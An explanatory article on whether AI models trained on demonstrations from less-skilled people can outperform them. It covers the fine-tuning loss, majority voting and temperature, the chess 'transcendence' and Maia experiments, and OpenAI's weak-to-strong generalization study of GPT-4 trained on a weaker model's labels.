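# Training AI models on demonstrations from people less skilled than the model

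## How models learn from demonstrations, and why a ceiling is expected

An AI model learns from demonstrations when someone shows how to do a task and a training program adjusts the model until it does something similar. A demonstration is one example of the task being done, such as an answer to a question, a label on a photograph, a chess move or a doctor's note. The demonstrator is whoever produces the example, usually a person and sometimes another model. Most chat assistants were trained partly this way, as were many robots and many programs that read medical images.

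A model trained on demonstrations learns to copy whatever the demonstrators do, including their mistakes. This matters little when the demonstrators are experts and the model is a beginner, but it matters a good deal when the model could do the task better than they can, because copying them might keep it at their level or lower it to that level. Experiments in chess, language, robotics and medicine have found this limit in some cases but not in others.

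In some fields, models already outperform skilled people or come close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with skilled people on the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models usually match or beat those people at coding and optimisation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can also finish some tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, though most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates. The professionals METR hires have about five years' experience on average, but they lack the background they would have in their own jobs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In medicine, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’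 like a doctor* (2026) covers a study in *Science* in which a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) points out that this comparison took place in a controlled simulation.

People still do better than models at much work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. So a programmer who writes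 sample answers to self-contained coding problems may well be less skilled than the model that learns from them, but a researcher who shows how to choose a project probably is not.

### From general training to demonstrations

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Predicting well requires a lot of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the model acquires in the process. The resulting model is still a poor assistant, since it may have learned a fact without learning to answer questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and responds with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to follow one another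 in the training text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit. Developers collect questions together with demonstrators' answers, often only a few thousand of them, and train the model further so that those answers become more probable. For each example the training program feeds in the question, reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the demonstrated answer, and shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly in the direction that raises those probabilities. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

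$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ the demonstrated answer, $N$ the number of examples, $\theta$ the parameters, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the model gives that answer to that question. The loss is minus the log probability of the demonstrated answer, averaged over the examples. A demonstrated answer adds nothing to the sum if the model gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so the loss is high when the model gives demonstrated answers low probability.

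The same formula is also used outside language. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), a robotics paper, replaces the question with the robot's observation and goal, and the answer with the recorded action. The paper does not assume that the recorded actions were good, and the loss does not require them to be, because it has no term for correctness. If a demonstrator writes a wrong answer, training makes that answer more probable, just as it would a right one.

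Suppose many demonstrators answer the same yes-or-no question, and 80% write "yes" and 20% write "no". A model that gives "yes" with probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$. This loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, falls to its minimum of 0.50 at $p = 0.8$, and rises to 0.93 at $p = 0.99$. So even if "yes" is correct, a model that is nearly certain of it has a higher loss than one that reproduces the demonstrators' split.

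This holds in general. Write $q$ for the way demonstrators actually distribute their answers to a question. With unlimited data, the average loss on that question is

$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy of $q$, measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are, and training cannot change it. The second term measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. A model trained perfectly by SFT would therefore behave as the demonstrators do, making the same mistakes equally often.

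### The ceiling argument

If SFT aims to copy the demonstrator, a ceiling seems to follow, because a perfect copy would behave identically and so perform the same on any test. Verma concludes that a model that imitates "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". On this view, more examples from the same demonstrator make the copy more accurate but do not raise the ceiling.

Adding more people does not help by itself either. If three demonstrators contribute equally and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on the same kind of question, a model that reproduces the mixture of their answers perfectly is right 80% of the time, less often than the best of them.

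All this is true of perfect copies. Applying it to real models requires three further assumptions, any of which can fail: that there is one demonstrator, or several who make the same mistakes; that the model copies exactly; and that the model has no relevant skill from earlier training.

Demonstrators often know different things. If a cardiologist answers the questions about hearts and a dermatologist answers the ones about skin, a model that copies both faithfully will do better across all the questions than either doctor. Demonstrators may also make different mistakes on the same questions, in which case their combined answers contain more information than any one person's. This is how a chess model can outplay every player it learned from.

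Models copy demonstrations exactly less often than the argument for a ceiling requires. The copy can be better or worse than the original, and it is often worse. Verma trained a model to use a search engine on examples in which a person searched, found the results inadequate, searched again and only then answered. The model learned to produce text of the right form, but on a real question it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had not learned when a second search is worthwhile, and Verma doubts that any list of examples could cover every situation that calls for that decision.

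But a model can also differ from its demonstrators in a useful way. Suppose a grader of eye photographs occasionally presses the wrong key. Nothing in a photograph predicts the slip, so a model trained on the grader's labels cannot learn when to make it and can only give the wrong label a small probability. The slips disappear if the developers take the model's most probable answer instead of drawing one at random according to the probabilities. In the yes-or-no example above, the same trained model, with the same loss, is right 80% of the time if the developers draw its answers at random and every time if they take the most probable one.

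The assumption that the model brings no skill of its own is reasonable for a classifier trained from scratch but implausible for a large language model, which has already been trained on text by people far more expert than the average demonstrator. Some of what it learned from that text is latent capability, meaning something the model can already do but does not yet do when asked. For example, someone who has never heard of Ulaanbaatar could write a hundred good answers to other geography questions, and a model trained on those answers might well name it as the capital of Mongolia.

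*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible results of training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels. The model could learn to imitate the supervisor, errors included, since it is trained to match those labels. Or the labels might only need to indicate which task is wanted, because the model already has the skill to do it. When Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, it performed better than the weaker model but worse than it would have with correct labels.

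Even after a model surpasses its demonstrators, its own latent capability can limit it. Verma also used reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Demonstrators' skill doesn't limit this method, but accuracy at the first attempt rose by only about two points, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The training had mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. These runs had small budgets, and bigger ones might improve the model further.

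Any ceiling depends on the examples and the process that produced them, which may involve more than a person writing answers. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that SFT cannot go beyond narrow or poor examples, because the loss offers no direct way to discover a wanted behaviour that never appears in them. But the paper denies that this makes SFT inherently weak, since the same loss applies whether the examples are a person's answers, the output of a long computer search, or a model's own attempts with the bad ones filtered out. If a demonstrator is right 80% of the time and a reliable checker removes every wrong answer, the remaining examples are all correct, so 80% is no longer the relevant figure.

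### Random and systematic error

How much a group of imperfect demonstrators can teach depends more on whether they make the same mistakes than on how often they make them. Random errors, such as slips, lapses of attention and guesses, differ from one demonstrator or occasion to the next. Systematic errors are those that many demonstrators make in the same way, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or because the case is easy to mistake for a different one.

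Suppose three people label yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$, for a total of 89.6%. If instead all three make mistakes on the same questions, they always agree, and the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single labeller.

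Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. In the table's middle case, each labeller is still right 80% of the time, but half of their mistakes are on a hard tenth of the questions, which everybody gets wrong.

| Number of labellers | All mistakes independent | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
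| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, the vote's accuracy approaches 90% but cannot exceed it, however many people vote. Voting can also lower accuracy. When each labeller has only a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of three independent labellers is right 35.2% of the time.

SFT can act as a vote of this kind even if nobody organises one. A model that sees thousands of similar questions, each answered by a different person, learns probabilities that reflect the whole group, and its most probable answer tends to be the one most of them would give. This removes random errors but not systematic ones, so the type of error matters a great deal in experiments on weak demonstrators. Burns and colleagues stress that their supervisor's mistakes are much harder to deal with than label noise spread evenly across examples, because they depend on the example. Randomly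 corrupting 20% of the labels therefore creates an easier problem than using labels from people who find 20% of the cases too hard.

### Ground truth, reference standards and the ceiling on a test

Every percentage so far rests on the assumption that someone knows the right answers, but often nobody does. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it, such as whether a patient's tumour is malignant. The reference standard is the answer that a study treats as correct when it scores a test, a doctor or a model. For a tumour, this might be a pathologist's report on a tissue sample. A good reference standard is close to the ground truth, but it can still be wrong because pathologists make mistakes too.

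Errors in the reference standard create a ceiling on testing, separate from the ceiling on learning. Suppose the standard for a yes-or-no question is wrong in 10% of cases. A model that is always right will score 90%, and a model that reproduces the standard's mistakes will score 100%. Tests of medical AI have run into this limit. The two ceilings can also hide each other. If the same doctors supply both the training labels and the reference standard, a model that has learned their systematic errors gets full marks, and the score doesn't show that the doctors' skill has limited the model.

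Medical studies usually report a test's sensitivity and specificity rather than its accuracy alone. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have a disease. A test that is positive for 90 of them and negative for 855 of the other 900 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A test that is negative for everyone has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, yet it is 90% accurate in this group, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when a disease is rare. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the reference standard used to classify people as having the disease or not.

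When there is no good reference standard, researchers often fall back on asking whether experts agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them. If two graders each call 10 photographs in 100 diseased, and pick the same photograph only five times, they still agree on 90 of the 100, because most of the photographs are easy to call healthy. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

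$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same rate of positive calls but assigned them at random. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.90 and $p_e$ is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa is 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa measures agreement between labellers, so a high value does not show that their labels are correct. Suppose the labellers who are each right 80% of the time answer questions for which half of the true answers are "yes". If they share all their mistakes, their kappa is 1, but their majority vote is still right only 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two labellers agree on only 68% of the questions and kappa falls to 0.36, yet the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

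## A chess model that outplays every player it learned from

Chess is a good way to test whether a model can surpass its demonstrators, because the skill of both is easy to measure. Players have numerical ratings, and the best chess programs, which are far stronger than any person, can judge individual moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to copy the games of weak players. Two of them became stronger than every player in their training data, a result the researchers call transcendence.

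The games came from Lichess, a free chess website whose database for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. Zhang and colleagues kept only games by players below a chosen rating and trained a small language model, with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of each game one character at a time. The text is a list of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end. The model was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and it got no reward for winning. It also had no earlier training, so abilities it already had can't explain its skill.

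The three models had rating caps of 1000, 1300 and 1500. Zhang and Malach (2024) give the average player's rating as about 1500 in *Transcendence*, a blog post on the same work, so all three models learned from fairly weak play.

To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues needed opponents of known strength, so they first had the chess engine Stockfish play several hundred games against rated bots on Lichess. Three of Stockfish's weaker settings earned ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, give or take 45 to 60 points. Each model then played 100 games against each setting and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

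The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 when they nearly always picked their most probable continuation, though another passage of the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so the gap is far too big to be an error in the ratings.

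An earlier example is Maia, a family of nine models that imitate Lichess players at different levels and each play better than the players they imitate. The weakest version imitates 1100-rated players but plays at about 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing against it to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and Malach say this version was the main inspiration for their work.

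### Temperature

A model trained on games gives a probability to every possible continuation, and something still has to turn those probabilities into a move. The usual method is to draw at random after adjusting the probabilities with a number called the temperature, $\tau$. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the standard definition, which for a single choice is

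$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's original probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the answers that were already most likely, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model always gives its most probable answer.

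Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and 20% choose each of three wrong ones. A model that has copied them perfectly plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At low temperatures it plays the right move every time, because that is the most common choice. Now suppose that 40% still find the right move, but 50% make the same blunder and 5% choose each of two other moves. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse, until it blunders every time.

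| Temperature | Right move, mistakes scattered | Right move, half make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 38.6% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 29.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The demonstrators are equally good in both columns, but their mistakes are random in one and systematic in the other. A low temperature amplifies whichever answer is most common.

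### Why the most probable move can beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues prove four propositions about this for an idealised model that has unlimited data and copies its demonstrators perfectly. They assume that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any question. Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the standard one, but the proofs use only the fact that both lead to the most probable answer as the temperature approaches 0.

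Proposition 1 is a version of the ceiling argument. If $k$ demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$ contribute equally, the model learns their average, $\bar f$, and its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that draws its answers from the learned probabilities therefore never beats the best demonstrator.

According to Proposition 2, a model that samples its answers at any low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if a model that always picks the most probable answer would. As in a majority vote, success depends on whether the most popular answer is usually right.

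Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In positions with four possible moves, a player who picks at random half the time plays the right move 62.5% of the time and each wrong move 12.5% of the time, because a quarter of the random picks are right. The right move is still the most probable if the player picks at random 99% of the time, but its probability is then 25.75%, against 24.75% for each of the others. A real model would need tens of thousands of examples of the same position to learn such a small difference.

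In Proposition 4, several specialists are each perfect in one area and guess everywhere else. With four specialists, four equally common types of position and four possible moves, each specialist is right 43.75% of the time overall. In any position, one specialist knows the answer and the other three guess, so averaging their move probabilities gives the right move 43.75% and each wrong move 18.75%. The most probable move is again always right, and the model beats every specialist as long as the test covers at least two of their areas.

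Real chess doesn't quite fit these assumptions. After about move 15 nearly every game is unique, so there aren't thousands of recorded moves to count for each position. The model has to treat similar positions alike, so the "vote" is among players who faced roughly the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that positions with similar prospects tend to be close together in the model's internal representation, which suggests that it does something like this.

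To find where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games between the 1000-capped model and Stockfish's weakest setting. The average was 37.8% at temperature 1 and just under 40% at temperature 0.001. This gain of 2.15 points can affect results because it was concentrated in certain positions, some of which gained more than 5 points, and avoiding a single blunder can decide a game. The model's move also matched Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of its moves still differed from Stockfish's, so removing random errors left plenty of room for improvement.

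### Variety and shared mistakes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-capped model failed to beat its cap because its demonstrators were too alike. On their account, a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is more than random slips.

The researchers tested this explanation by measuring how varied the players' moves were. They took the positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games from each dataset and calculated the entropy of the moves played there. They scaled it so that 0 means everyone played the same move and 1 means players chose all the legal moves equally often. The average was highest for the 1000 cap, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500, as the explanation predicts.

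This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only three models, and positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames. Entropy also measures how varied the players' moves are, not whether their mistakes are independent. If half the players find the best move and half make the same blunder, the entropy is the same as if they were split between two equally good moves.

This explanation also fits the Maia models poorly, because even the versions that imitate 1500-rated and 1900-rated players play above the level of their demonstrators. Perhaps a model of this size can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board, which would explain why all three models trained on capped games reached about that level. Larger models can play better when they learn from better examples. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes models of up to 270 million parameters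 that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and solve challenging chess problems without searching ahead. Those models had both more parameters and a better teacher, so their results don't show which mattered. Training a larger model on the same capped games would be a more direct test.

Imitation does preserve some human mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. This would be much harder if such blunders were purely random. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found most of the documented human biases it looked for in Maia's play. For instance, Maia favours captures and checks, and plays fewer moves at the edges of the board than Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Lowering the temperature would not remove these mistakes, because Maia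 already plays the move it rates most likely, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains.

A model that reproduces a weak player's mistakes may still have the knowledge to avoid them. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single model that takes a player's rating as input and predicts the move someone at that level would make. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state with about 96% accuracy, and the rating setting made almost no difference to that accuracy.

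Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns that internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on internal states from the highest setting, so most of the improvement did not depend on training on the weak settings.

The experiment shows that a model can imitate a weak player accurately without losing what it learned elsewhere. It doesn't show that weak players' games contain strong players' knowledge, because Maia-2 could already solve these positions at a higher setting and had learned from strong players as well as weak ones.

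### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. In denoising, the model removes their random errors. In selection, it learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In generalization, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

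They tested all three with about 54,500 invented facts about fictional people, places and works, which could not have appeared in any language model's pretraining data. Simulated demonstrators, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. They then trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

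In the denoising experiment, every demonstrator knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 demonstrators, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. This works because about 20 demonstrators give the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 are split among many false ones. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single demonstrator, as expected from Proposition 1.

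Selection gets around Proposition 1 by dropping the assumption that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose the cardiologist and dermatologist from the earlier example are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. Each scores 70% on a test that covers both fields equally. If each field's specialist writes 80% of the answers in that field, a perfect copy scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$, even at temperature 1. If the specialists write only 20% of the answers in their own fields, the copy scores 58%, which is worse than either doctor.

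Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which copies two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the score that $a$ would get on question $x$, $g_a(x)$ is the share of answers to that question that come from $a$, and the average is over the test questions. In words, people have to write more about the things they know better than the other person does. Nobody has to estimate how skilled they are, because their choice of topics does the weighting.

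In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas. Each demonstrator knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about familiar areas. With enough demonstrators, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, but accuracy dropped when the demonstrators wrote more about areas they didn't know.

Generalization was much harder. In a typical question, the model had to name the award a film's screenwriter had received, when one demonstrator knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The model had trained on 80,000 two-step facts that a single demonstrator could have supplied, and it could recall nearly all the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of the new questions correctly. A baseline that used simple shortcuts scored 20%. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%.

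Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate answer (the screenwriter's name) before the final one. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task from generalization back into selection, because some demonstrator knows the answer to each step. They also note that their scheme does not cover discovering entirely new skills.

### Four meanings of "better than humans"

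Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already listed five ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. Three of them, noise, specialization and interpolation, correspond roughly to denoising, selection and generalization. As an example of interpolation, suppose one guest knows that a hotel room costs $80 with breakfast and parking and $70 with breakfast only. Another knows the $80 price and that the room costs $65 with parking only. Neither guest can work out the price of the room with no extras, but a model that has learned from both can infer that it is $55, assuming each extra has a fixed charge.

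Cunningham's fourth mechanism is better priors, where the model starts with different assumptions about what patterns to expect. A model trained on old astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, and so predict new observations better than the people who made the records. The fifth is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to make one. A model trained to predict their judgements can search for something they would rate highly, and so produce better work than they could demonstrate.

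How impressive this is depends on what "better than humans" means. Cunningham distinguishes four grades, each comparing the model's average squared error with a different human standard. Suppose Ann and Bob each estimate the same two quantities, both of which are really 100. Ann says 98 and 120, and Bob says 110 and 96.

| Grade | The model's error must be no greater than | Limit in the example |
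|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | 130 |
| Medium | the error of the people's average answer | 40 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 58 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | 10 |

Bob is the best single person, with squared errors of 100 and 16, which average 58. The two people's average answers, 104 and 108, have an average squared error of 40, so a model that learned to give them would be better than Bob. It would still not be super-strong, because Ann is closer on the first question and Bob is closer on the second. The medium grade is harder to reach than the strong one here, but it can be easier with other numbers.

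Transcendence, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is close to the strong grade but is measured by a score instead of squared error. Cunningham argues that averaging out noise and combining specialists can reach the first three grades, but that super-strong performance needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The chess result fits this argument, because a model that follows the majority plays moves that many of its demonstrators would have found, only more consistently. Zhang and colleagues say their work is not evidence that models can produce solutions that a human expert could not.

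### Tasks without a score

A chess game has a clear winner, and an engine can evaluate moves without the demonstrators' opinions. Much of what people want from a chat assistant can't be scored this way. On some tasks, human judgement is the ground truth. Cunningham's examples include deciding what a sentence means and whether a post breaks a website's rules, when the official answer is whatever most paid raters decide. A model can be more consistent than the average rater on such tasks, but it can't be right when all the raters are wrong.

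Voting is also harder to apply to open-ended work such as film reviews, because no two people write the same review, while thousands of players can choose the same chess move. A language model applies temperature to each token separately, and choosing the most probable token each time may not produce the most probable answer. The same problem can arise in the chess experiment, because those models write moves one character at a time. For example, if a model gives the pawn move "e4" a probability of 40% and the knight moves "Nf3" and "Nc3" 30% each, the most likely move is "e4", but the most likely first character is "N", with 60%. A model that always picks the most probable character would therefore move a knight.

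*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves the general point and compares three language models at ordinary and low temperatures. All three did better at low temperature on competition mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. The paper also tests them on 805 everyday requests, such as film reviews and recommendations, with another language model judging the responses. Two of the models did better at low temperature, but Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 7.05% to 5.29%.

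Lowering a model's temperature doesn't always help, even on questions with definite answers. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. When Talwar and colleagues lowered the temperature of the original Qwen2.5-7B, its mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 63.1%. But for a version already trained to follow instructions, the mathematics score rose only from 73.1% to 75.4%, and the score on difficult science questions fell slightly, from 35.9% to 35.1%.

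Choosing the most probable whole answer tends to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below 1. When Talwar and colleagues trained the original Qwen model to favour probable whole answers, it collapsed into giving answers that were much too short.

Models that have to keep writing can fall into repetitive loops. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) had models write texts of a fixed length, using several common rules that discard improbable tokens. At temperature 1, ten models fell into loops in 96% to 100% of their texts under five of these rules, and six newer models did so in 56% to 81%.

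## GPT-4 trained on labels from a much weaker model

The chess models trained on capped games could outplay their demonstrators only by combining what was already in those games. A large language model also has latent capabilities from pretraining, which even poor demonstrations might bring out.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a model can learn from a less capable supervisor. They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models whose work they can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. No such model existed in 2023, so they used a small language model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the future model. This makes experiments quick, and because the researchers have the correct answers, they can measure how much the poor labels reduce the larger model's performance. However, a small model's mistakes may not resemble a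 person's.

### Three training runs

Each experiment starts with a dataset that has correct labels. The researchers fine-tune the small model, called the weak supervisor, on the correct labels for half of the examples and have it label the other half. They then fine-tune the large model, called the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it can do the task.

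The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model with correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

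PGR doesn't measure how much the student learned from the labels, because its baseline is the supervisor's score rather than the student's own score before fine-tuning. A large model that scored 75% before any fine-tuning and learned nothing from the labels would also have a PGR of 0.5.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The main results use a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

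Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as science, common sense and ethics. They converted these to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model names the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions to score a chatbot's answers during later training, so this task is the closest to how chat assistants learn from people. All three tasks ask for a choice or a single move, whereas demonstrators often produce written answers.

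### Half the gap on language, a tenth on reward modelling

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, although the median PGR was only about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. PGR generally rose as the student grew, which is encouraging for supervising ever larger models.

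A change to the training loss raised that median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues call the change an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the supervisor's label is the target that the student's answer moves towards. The new target mixes the label with the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes" for question $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

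Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student still favors "yes". Early in training, when $\alpha$ is small, the student learns the task from the labels. Later, its prediction can differ from a label when it is confident.

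The confidence loss only makes sense if the student's confident answers are better than the supervisor's. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the two models were close in size. The researchers also set the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which relied on knowing that half of the correct answers were "yes".

Results were worse on chess puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student got larger. Fine-tuning on the weak labels left some students worse at the puzzles than they had been before. Burns and colleagues got better results by having the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. This method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

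Reward modelling had the lowest PGR of the three, typically about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Training the models beforehand on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers could not explain why reward modelling did worse than the language tasks. The difference matters because developers often use comparison feedback (a judgement of which of two answers is better) when people can't write good answers themselves.

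Weak demonstrators could instead label only the cases they are sure of. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, rated as low as 800 or below. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, but harder examples generally raised accuracy further. Leaving out the hard cases therefore tends to lower accuracy, even when every remaining label is correct.

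### How students come to copy mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues found that students move towards this result during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. Since it had seen no example twice, it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's labels rather than memorising particular examples.

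The students' PGR was higher at their best point in training than at the end, by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling. Finding that point requires correct labels, so stopping there is not a usable method. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on fresh examples gained only about a third as much as stopping at the best point.

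The copying also shows in how often the student and supervisor agree. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and its student agrees with it on 75%. The student must then share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 15% of the questions, because they can agree on the right answer on at most 60%. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong.

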